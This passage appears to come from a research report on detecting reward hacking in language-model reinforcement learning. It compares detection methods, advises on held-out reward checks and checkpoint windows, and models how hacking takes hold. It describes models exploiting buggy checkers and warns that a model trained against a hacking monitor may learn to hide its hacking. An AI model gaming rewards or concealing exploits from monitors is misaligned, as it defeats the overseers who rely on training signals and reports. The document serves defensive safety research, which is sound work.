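More elaborate methods don't always improve on simple ones. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen2.5 model trained on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the answer checker. A classifier that read the model's internal activity detected hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple output checks such as string matching. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment can't show whether internal activity would help detect subtle ones.

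The table compares the main options. Lead time means warning before hacking becomes common.

| Method | Evidence of lead time | Likely cause of false alarms | Does it identify the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimates | None so far | Any sudden gain in ability | No |
| Questions about known hacks | About 40 steps in one coding experiment | An ability that the model isn't using | Yes, if it is among the known hacks |
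| Importance sampling | A trend in the first few checkpoints, outside reinforcement learning | Erratic estimates | Yes, for exploit types used to train the copy |
| Distance from a trusted policy | Not tested within a run | Any unusual policy, including a better one | No |
| A language model reading attempts | Can notice hacks at a few percent of attempts | Honest answers that look suspicious | Usually |
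| A held-out check of true reward | Peaked about 60 steps before sustained hacking in the same coding experiment | Noise, or a harmless dip in performance | No, but it shows that something is wrong |

### What a training team could do now

The first priority is to read sampled attempts throughout training. A language model can screen all of them, while people read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, since the screen may miss an unfamiliar exploit. The results should not be used in the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that a model trained against a hacking monitor may learn to hide its hacking instead of stopping.

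A team should also keep checks of true reward that training never uses, such as hidden tests, copies of problems with the loopholes closed, or answers that experts grade by hand. These checks have to measure something that the proxy leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a stronger judge reduced hacking but didn't prevent it when the list of criteria omitted important kinds of failure. The paper also proposes a signal based on the probabilities that the policy gives to text, which detected when a model trained with a weak judge stopped improving. This signal could help a team decide when to run checks that take more work.

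Checkpoints need to be close together around the onset, but nobody can predict when it will happen. One solution is to save a checkpoint at every step and keep only the most recent ones until something looks wrong. A model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping the last 50 checkpoints requires about 400 gigabytes. Restarting training exactly also requires the optimiser's internal state, which can take several times as much space as the parameters.

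Researchers can use those checkpoints to study the geometry of the loss landscape afterwards. They could estimate the LLC at 20 checkpoints around the onset instead of at every step of every run, which would leave time to vary the sampler's settings. Gradient norms take little compute, so they can be recorded throughout training. Susceptibilities might help researchers find the training problems from which the model learned to hack.

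If hacking has already begun, closing the loophole may not be enough. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model could still exploit the tests after 80 steps of honest reward. It is probably safer to return to an earlier checkpoint, which the moving window makes possible, and then fix the reward. Without that fix, the cause of the hacking would remain.

### If the onset is a geometric transition

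If exploitation began with a geometric transition, the LLC could help detect exploits that nobody had thought of, which most of the other methods are less suited to do. Asking a model about known hacks requires examples of them, and importance sampling requires a copy of the model trained on them. An LLC estimate requires neither. A change in the estimate would show only that the model had moved to a different solution, so engineers would then read attempts from before and after the change to find out whether the new solution was honest.

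A team could also use the free energy formula to predict whether making the exploit more complex or reducing the extra reward it earns would delay the switch more. That requires much better estimates than are available now.

A geometric transition wouldn't guarantee an early warning, because the old solution can stay the same until the model switches to the exploit. If the switch is fast, it might be complete before anyone could react to the alarm.

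### If the onset is the amplification of a rare behaviour

If training amplifies a rare behaviour, there may be no second valley to find, and the most useful thing to measure is how often the model already hacks. Detecting hacks at lower rates then gives a team more time. If 10,000 attempts contain no hacks, and whoever read them would have caught any, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. In the earlier replicator example, where the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.1 per step, hacking takes 81 steps to go from 0.03% to half of all attempts, but only 22 steps from 10%.

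A team could estimate the speed from earlier runs, as Deng and colleagues' simulator does, and update the forecast as the first hacks appear.

Amplification would also make early action more effective. A few dozen hacks among 10,000 attempts are enough for a team to find a loophole and close it while the model still solves most problems in other ways. If it can't close the loophole, the team can withhold the problems on which the model hacks most often or include more that the model can solve honestly, and neither step depends on the shape of the loss landscape.
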